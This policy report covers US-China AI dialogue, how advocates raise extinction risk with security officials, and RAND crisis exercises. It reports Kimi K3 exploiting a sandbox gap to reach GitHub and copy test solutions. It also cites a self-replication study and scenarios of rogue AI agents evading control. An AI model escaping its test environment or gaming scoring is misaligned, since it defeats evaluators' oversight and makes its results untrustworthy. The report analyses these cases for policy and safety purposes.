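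American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

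Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress that November, when they met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this required little of either country. Three months later, at the AI summit in Paris, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused to.

Scientists reached more detailed agreements than governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its developers. Participants discussed the loss of human control again at later meetings in Venice and Shanghai. These scientists can't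 commit their governments, but some advise officials, and the meetings show that Chinese and Western researchers share the concern.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Official talks resumed in September 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's chairs. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

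At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

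Neither announcement explained how the channel would work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He thinks both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side and have technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks any incident involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

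Triolo's first condition may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI was slow to warn Australia about the Medicare breach partly because the company itself didn't know about it. A channel between governments can carry only what companies have noticed and reported.

### What followed by December

On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this and his warning that the two would keep competing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would happen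 after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding Bessent described. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. As of 28 November, neither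 government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn. A speaker should find out what that round produced before citing it, because the scheduled date shows only that both sides were willing to meet. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

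The two presidents' public remarks don't suggest that they think they are in the assurance game. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In Shenzhen, he called it "almost completely good" and promised to resist any "globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Leaders who think the danger is small have little reason to discuss pacing, but they may still want to hear about accidents.

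### What Beijing means by control

Chinese leaders' standard phrase on AI is that it must remain under human control. The phrase appears in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and Xi repeated it to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It could mean anything from having a commander approve a strike to containing a superintelligence.

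China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance for developers and regulators. Its first edition, published in 2024, describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. Few American government documents go that far. Version 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, adds preventing loss of control to its principles. But it also applies the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, to the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which an American official would call misuse.

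Two related Chinese words can mislead negotiators. *Anquan* means both safety and security. *Kekong* means controllable, but the industrial slogan *zizhu kekong* refers to technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. An American who hears through an interpreter that China wants "secure and controllable" AI may think of alignment when the speaker means Chinese-made chips.

Some Chinese researchers clearly mean the same thing by "loss of control" as their Western colleagues. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University report that a model from Meta copied itself in five of ten trials and one from Alibaba in nine. The researchers had given the models software tools and told them to copy themselves, so the experiment is evidence that the models can do so, but not that they are inclined to.

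None of this proves that China's leaders fear loss of control. Xi has also urged other countries to take up open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, The Daily Jagran reports. Since nobody can withdraw a published model, a government that was very worried about escape would probably be more cautious about open-source AI. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, makes the more modest proposal that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could do that without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

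### The Moonshot incident

In August 2026 the American research firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a cybersecurity test. The firm ran the test in an environment it had built with software from the UK's AI Security Institute, though some reports, including The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), called it a British government environment.

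Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the test environment was supposed to cut the model off from the internet but blocked only incoming traffic. Kimi K3 found this gap while inspecting the environment. Without hacking anyone, it used ordinary commands to reach the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the test's published solutions instead of solving the problem. Frontier Security's chief executive called this "specification gaming", meaning that the model satisfied the scoring rule without doing the intended task.

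The incident was much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, and the model got out because its environment was badly configured. It helps the shared-danger argument because a Chinese model behaved much as American ones had, which makes it harder for either government to blame the problem on the other's bad engineering. In one way it is more worrying than that attack, because anyone could already download Kimi K3.

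But American officials can easily draw the opposite lesson. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training its model on the outputs of American models. In November Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne). If a speaker presents Kimi K3 as evidence of a shared danger, some listeners will probably see only a danger from China.

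### Promises that cost nothing

Sceptics call such agreements cheap talk, a game theory term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly change the payoffs. The objection applies even in the assurance game. A country that plans to race gets −5 if its rival paces and −20 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to pace and will promise to pace too, whether or not it means to. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990.

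People cooperate more than this reasoning suggests. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness found that players who announced their intentions before choosing usually coordinated on the better outcome. But the players had only small sums at stake and didn't have to answer to generals or voters.

A better reply is that a rival has reason to believe an incident report, because a government that admits one of its companies lost control of a system embarrasses itself and may reveal something about the system. Reports would also give each side some evidence of how seriously the other takes the danger. They wouldn't show whether either country is pacing its AI development, and a government could report small accidents while hiding large ones.

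A promise about military AI is harder to check. A human who approves a machine's recommendations in two seconds is formally involved, but an inspector couldn't tell how much thought went into each decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The understanding might still change how each side trains its officers, even if the other side can't verify it.

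### Talks as a brake on the leader

Some officials suspect that China wants talks to slow the United States while China catches up. The game supports part of this concern. It gives both countries the same gain from racing alone, 10 points, but the country in the lead may expect more. If the United States expected 20 points, racing alone would give it 20 − 15 = 5, which beats the −2 from mutual pacing, so it would race even at the higher chances of losing control. Racing alone beats mutual pacing whenever the expected gain is above 13 points.

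Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks (VOA). Chinese officials may suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep China in second place. The complaints in Geneva about export restrictions are consistent with that suspicion.

The two suspicions are strong objections to using the dialogue as a first step towards limits without telling officials, but not to the present dialogue itself, because a phone line and an exchange of testing methods don't slow anyone down. An advocate who eventually wants limits would do better to say so and explain what evidence from China would have to come first.

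### The price of looking soft on China

An American official who recommends sharing anything with China takes a political risk. City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December about how his company's banned chips had reached China, senators of both parties said they didn't believe him. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, reportedly told him, "You sold out your country." The hearing was about chips, not safety, but an official considering a joint test programme with Chinese scientists would have noticed its tone.

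Trump has more freedom than most, as Richard Nixon did when he went to China in 1972. He met Xi three times in 2026, and his Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. So the administration could talk about accidents and restrict exports in the same week, though analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new restrictions could strain the improved relationship. Because the AI dialogue runs through the trade mechanism, a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt it.

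Officials below the president have less protection. They can most easily defend the incident channel as a source of warning, since Washington might learn through it about a failure in a Chinese laboratory that satellites would miss. This argument doesn't require anyone to trust Beijing, but it only supports exchanging information. An official who wants both countries to slow down still has to persuade colleagues that the danger is large and that Chinese leaders think so too.

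## Extinction risk and the credibility of the speaker

Some advocates fear that they take a political risk when they tell security professionals that AI could kill everyone, as an official does who recommends working with China. They are often advised to leave out the word "extinction."

The word "extinction" entered policy debate mainly through a statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. This helped attract impressive signatories, but it left officials without guidance on what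 to do next.

### Disbelief and lost standing

An official may reject the extinction claim and still take the speaker's advice about securing a network. Most respondents to the IST survey might react this way, since they thought extinction very unlikely but loss of control quite possible. The speaker's reputation suffers only if the official instead decides that anyone who talks about extinction has poor judgement, and ignores the advice about the network too.

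Suppose an official thinks 70% of people who give talks on AI have sound judgement, and expects 80% of the others to bring up extinction. The table shows how much the official would then trust a speaker, depending on how many speakers with sound judgement are known to bring it up. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of sound speakers who mention extinction | Trust in a speaker who mentions it | Trust in a speaker who doesn't |
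|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 90% |
| 60% | 64% | 82% |

The official in this example never considers whether the claim is true. The penalty for making it shrinks as the number of respected people who make it grows.

### Fellows and their donors

A speaker can lose credibility by association with a movement. Effective altruism, which seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, has made AI catastrophe one of its main causes. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the movement, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, and at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. A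 1970 law allows such arrangements, but critics called them a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from more immediate rules for technology companies.

This episode is more relevant to national security professionals than most of the evidence because some fellows worked in security departments. Journalists and critics found the funding suspicious, but the episode doesn't show that military officers or diplomats thought less of the fellows they worked with. Two of the senators continued to work on the subject after the exposure. Rounds introduced the 2025 bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI, and Blumenthal co-sponsored a bill that covers loss of control.

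Speakers who avoid the word "extinction" can still be associated with it through their funders. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models and had also funded CNAS. CNAS later advised practitioners to put catastrophic risks ahead of existential ones. A critic of Open Philanthropy can still object to CNAS as easily as to a group that regularly talks about extinction.

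### Sacks and the charge of fear-mongering

A separate problem is that some people suspect AI companies of hype. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on social media that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit one company and burden its competitors. Two months earlier, Sacks had written that "doomer" narratives about AI were wrong.

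Sacks was a venture capitalist with a political job, and he was arguing against state regulation of AI. His attack shows that a company's warning could bring public hostility from the White House, but it is weak evidence about career officials. The Pentagon went on dealing with Anthropic for months afterwards and still wanted its product despite the company's warnings. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the contract talks broke down in early 2026 over the product's use for autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, and members of Congress soon introduced bills to write the company's restrictions into law.

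### "Safety" becomes a partisan word

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he put "AI opportunity" ahead of "AI safety", which he described as the focus of an earlier summit. But he acknowledged some dangers. In a passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile governments of using AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy on people, and promised to block them.

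Vance was addressing world leaders and technology executives, and he complained about caution in general. A speaker could reasonably infer that "safety" had become a poor word to use with his administration, while threats from adversaries remained an acceptable topic. The speech is weak evidence of what intelligence analysts or military planners thought of either.

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth,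 said it had concentrated on security from the start.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle warned an audience of security specialists that losing oversight of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Kyle (2025) also told the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves". The British case suggests that a minister thought "security" a better label than "safety", but it does not support the idea that he had to leave out the danger of uncontrolled AI to get a hearing in Munich.

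The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He didn't blame talk of extinction, but that standard excludes extinction, whether he meant it to or not, because nobody can demonstrate it in advance. It is easier to demonstrate that an AI agent can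 break out of a test environment, and several agents did so a year later.

Politicians made both decisions. Neither name change reveals whether the security professionals who work with these institutes had lost respect for them.

### What happened when ControlAI said it plainly

The best evidence against avoiding the word "extinction" comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement that acknowledged an extinction risk from AI and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García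 Martínez's account of the briefings, reports that one in three supported it, although people had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never back such strong wording.

She began with the 2023 statement and handed lawmakers the list of signatories, so that she wasn't making the claim on her own authority. If an unknown adviser says that AI could cause extinction, she explains, the listener asks how, and the adviser has to prove it on the spot. Lawmakers read the list, and some remarked on finding Bill Gates there. She explained what worried the signatories only after that.

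Some lawmakers objected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, that Bengio had no company to promote, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good answer to the charge that all the warnings are sales talk, though it doesn't show that they are correct. Others believed the danger but despaired of doing anything about it. She heard, for example, that governments couldn't even get suicide videos off the internet.

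García Martínez distrusts polite feedback and counts actions instead, and a public signature is a fairly demanding action for a politician. Her figures refute the prediction that nobody would sign. But she is reporting on her own campaign, and the figures cover only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, some of them after repeated emails. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether more or fewer would have signed a statement about "serious risks". We also don't know whether the two thirds who declined thought less of ControlAI afterwards, which a test of reputational harm would have to measure.

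### Why officials may respond differently

Legislators take public positions as part of their job, but a serving officer or intelligence analyst usually can't endorse a campaign, and one who speaks out of turn may lose a promotion or a superior's trust. Legislators also care about voters, so García Martínez showed them a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before release. An analyst writing a threat assessment isn't supposed to give a poll any weight.

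The two groups also differ in what they know. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Members of the Commons typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing can be the most detailed account a member hears. A defence ministry has its own specialists, who will check a speaker's claims and may have heard them before. A list of names will probably impress them less. But some parliamentary staff were sceptical too, including one who told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

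A Lords debate in January 2026 shows how differently legislators and security officials speak about the same risk. In Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*, a peer who thanked ControlAI for help with the speech called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. The peer quoted the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, on AI systems that might evade human control, then cited the 2023 statement on extinction. The peer could draw on McCallum's authority while going further than McCallum had in his own lecture, where he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

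### What Mullen and Rice signed

Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser, both signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, named them in a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), and CyberScoop also reported their signatures. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including seven former members of Congress.

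Mullen and Rice endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the statement as building on earlier letters, including the 2023 one on extinction. The 2023 signatories warned of extinction without proposing a remedy. The 2025 statement itself names no danger, though its press release mentions extinction at the end of a list that begins with economic disruption. A speaker can therefore say that Mullen and Rice want superintelligence stopped for now, but saying that they have warned of human extinction would go beyond what they signed.

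Two other veterans explained their positions in comments published with the statement. Jon Wolfsthal objected to presenting the debate as a struggle between "doomers and optimists" and wrote about keeping technology under human control. Mark Beall did mention extinction, but he attributed the warning to AI researchers and said prudent people should listen to it. Like García Martínez, he relied on the researchers' authority rather than his own.

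All four had left the posts for which the audience knows them, so they had less to lose than a serving official. But Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed along with Rice, which weakens the idea that only one political camp makes such demands. Jack Shanahan gave *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a qualified endorsement and still co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey a year later.

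### Are officials privately more worried than they seem?

Pluralistic ignorance might explain why people avoid the subject even if few would punish a speaker for raising it. Officials may worry in private, see that nobody else mentions it, and conclude that their colleagues aren't worried. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students believed other students were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves.

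Nobody seems to have tested this on security professionals and AI. The IST survey offers some support, because its respondents often described their colleagues as slower than they were to see what was coming. In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner describe a "gap between judgment and action" in a community that has already reached a verdict. But most respondents were AI specialists, and their colleagues may really be less worried. Shanahan and Reiner also blame institutions that can't act, which is a different problem from people being afraid to speak.

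The survey counts against the hypothesis for extinction. IST kept the answers confidential, so respondents had little reason to hide their fears, yet most put the chance of extinction below 1%. Any hidden worry among them is more likely to be about losing control.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by asking a broad sample of officials just two questions, how likely they think AI is to escape human control and how they think a typical colleague would answer. If the median official said 30% but guessed that colleagues would say 10%, the result would support the hypothesis, and publishing it might make the subject easier to raise. If both figures were 10%, speakers would have to conclude that officials are silent because they lack concern.

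### Leaving it out or saying it

A speaker may have good reasons to leave out extinction risk. Independent testing, better network security and an emergency plan are worth having even if AI could never cause extinction. In a 20-minute talk, describing one plausible failure well may do more good than defending the claim the audience finds hardest to accept. Audiences also don't expect an expert on biological weapons to state all their other beliefs first.

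Leaving extinction out of the argument becomes harder to defend when it is the speaker's main reason for taking part in the discussion. Security professionals look for hidden motives as part of their work, and they can usually find the evidence online. Daniel Colson, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in 2023, tried to distance himself from effective altruism after prosecutors charged one of the movement's largest donors with fraud. Matsakis found a 2016 speaker biography that described his work to start effective altruism groups at every college. His past was not discreditable, but his attempt to play it down became part of the story.

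Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mentioning extinction lowers an official's trust in the speaker by 10 points, while concealing a concern about it lowers that trust by 40 points if the official finds out. Concealment then makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Anyone who has published on the subject or taken money from a well-known donor should expect a higher chance than that.

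Concealment can also produce the wrong policy. An official who supports AI testing because of bioweapons may write a rule that requires tests only for bioweapons. The official would consider the rule a success, even though it would be useless against a system that evades oversight. The speaker could hardly object without revealing the concern they had concealed.

Likewise, a recruit who joins an AI policy group because of China has no particular reason to work on extinction risk, and may think the best use of the job is to speed up the American programme. Some people do change their focus, as Beall may have done, but Tarun Chhabra was still talking mainly about China after he joined Anthropic. Two cases are too few to show how often recruits change. An organisation that needs people to work on extinction risk would be unwise to count on it, and should at least describe that work before hiring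 them.

A speaker can open with a specific failure and a specific request, then state their concern about extinction plainly, with something like: "I also think there is a small chance that this ends in human extinction. The evidence for that is much weaker, and you don't need to agree with me to support this test." The speaker should also say who pays for the work. An official can then reject the extinction claim without wondering what else the speaker is holding back. Nobody has shown that this works better than leaving extinction out, but it is honest, and it removes the risk that officials will later discover a concern the speaker hid.

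A speaker's credibility also depends on using numbers carefully. The Future of Life Institute's poll for the 2025 statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100, which counts everyone with no opinion as an opponent. For an official who notices this, it is a better reason to distrust the speaker than the use of the word "extinction".

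### After the warnings of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a speaker could cite Dario Amodei's one-in-four estimate and the open letter from AI companies' employees instead of relying on an older statement from 2023. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the letter's signatories also ask the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI.

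By the reasoning in the invented example above, these warnings should have reduced the penalty for raising extreme dangers, because officials now hear about such dangers from many more people with technical knowledge. The effect is probably weaker for company heads, whom some officials already suspect of advertising. Several of the warnings were about losing control of AI, so a speaker can't cite them all as endorsements of the claim about extinction.

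Hostility was still easy to find in the Trump administration. The president dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax that September, and the Pentagon's AI chief called proposals to slow down "unilateral disarmament". The second remark attacks the remedy, which suggests that a speaker at the Pentagon may now lose more standing by asking for a slowdown than by mentioning extinction, though one official's remark is thin evidence. There are still no measurements for career staff, from either before or after the warnings.

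## Briefings and exercises, and how to tell whether they persuade

Advocates present the case about AI risk to officials mainly through briefings and tabletop exercises. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. Accounts of both methods describe what officials said and chose, but nobody seems to have measured whether the officials' beliefs changed.

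### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath on the forum LessWrong, is one of the fullest accounts of American briefings. Orpheus, who worked for the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Most of the staffers were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. They handled technology policy, so their reactions are only a rough guide to those of military officers or diplomats.

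In a typical meeting, Orpheus talked about global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused for questions. Staff asked about extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without losing to China. Many also asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus hadn't brought. In about one in ten offices, the member of Congress was considering introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's.

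Many staff seemed worried about extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. They were glad that somebody was working on the problem but had no plans to work on it themselves, because each had about a hundred other priorities. Orpheus counted about four people who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, or 6% to 8% of the meetings. Most of the trip's value probably came from finding these people.

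The meetings provide less evidence about loss of control because Orpheus mentioned it as one item in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it the main point. Orpheus would emphasize it more if doing the meetings again.

In a later comment on the dialogue, Orpheus wrote that telling policymakers AI is a big deal for national security had become less useful because this was already well established. Orpheus advised speakers to instead explain specific ways AI could cause harm, especially through misalignment, and to bring a specific request, such as draft legislative language or a memo to a particular agency. Orpheus also advised them to explain why Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology, developing it before any adversary can, won't work for AI. The main reason Orpheus gave was misalignment.

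This is one person's judgement, but it fits the IST survey, in which most respondents already ranked misuse among their top threats. Officials who haven't worked on AI may still need the general case.

### A crisis in two hours

RAND runs the best-documented exercises, a series called "Day After" because players face the aftermath of an AI breakthrough or disaster. By October 2025, the researchers had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. That works out to about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

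Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe how a run works:

1. RAND invites 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge. They don't need to prepare.
2. Players take the roles of the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.
3. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. They ask questions, discuss courses of action and recommend one to the president.
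4. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again.
5. The facilitator asks them to reconsider what they chose in the first turn. RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs.

### China, terrorists or a rogue AI

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

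The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Locking down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

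Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they wanted faster attribution. They also looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Once players knew that an AI system was to blame, they tried to work out its intent, the missing part of the threat formula. They asked for an analysis of its motives and psychology and for a way to communicate with it. They also wanted to attack it, and the options they considered ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In all four runs, players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis.

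That is weaker support than it seems for the argument that loss of control is a shared danger, because the players did not have to decide whether AI agents could do such a thing. It was a premise of the scenario. Someone can give sensible advice based on a premise for two hours and still think it far-fetched afterwards.

According to Smith and colleagues' headcounts, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government staff, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also chose many of the officials because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it.

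### One scenario, opposite advice

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up the American one. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. They had all heard the same story, so the difference must have come from beliefs they already held or from the discussion. A questionnaire before the first turn would have helped distinguish these explanations.

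Cyber Surprise is closer to a conventional espionage crisis. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on six sessions, describes a Chinese AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the system might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

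Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining American access before they lost it, and some suggested trying to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". An advocate of restraint watching these sessions could have reported that the players took advanced AI very seriously, but the players' advice would have made a dangerous race worse.

RAND has since used games from Cyber Surprise and four other scenarios to study loss of control. Its *Infinite Potential* report on that subject draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026.

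### A virus and a national champion

The Viral Uplift exercise begins with the accidental release of a virus that someone designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only strengthened it, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them.

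Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The 25 people who answered the IST survey's section on chemical and biological weapons also put early warning first. This is some evidence that specialists favor early warning, but early warning places no obligation on AI companies. A speaker who used the biological threat to win support for testing models would have to check whether listeners supported the testing itself.

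Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France each involved 15 to 20 senior officials, who are closer to the professionals this report covers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, an AI model from a state-funded developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

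Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time arguing about whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

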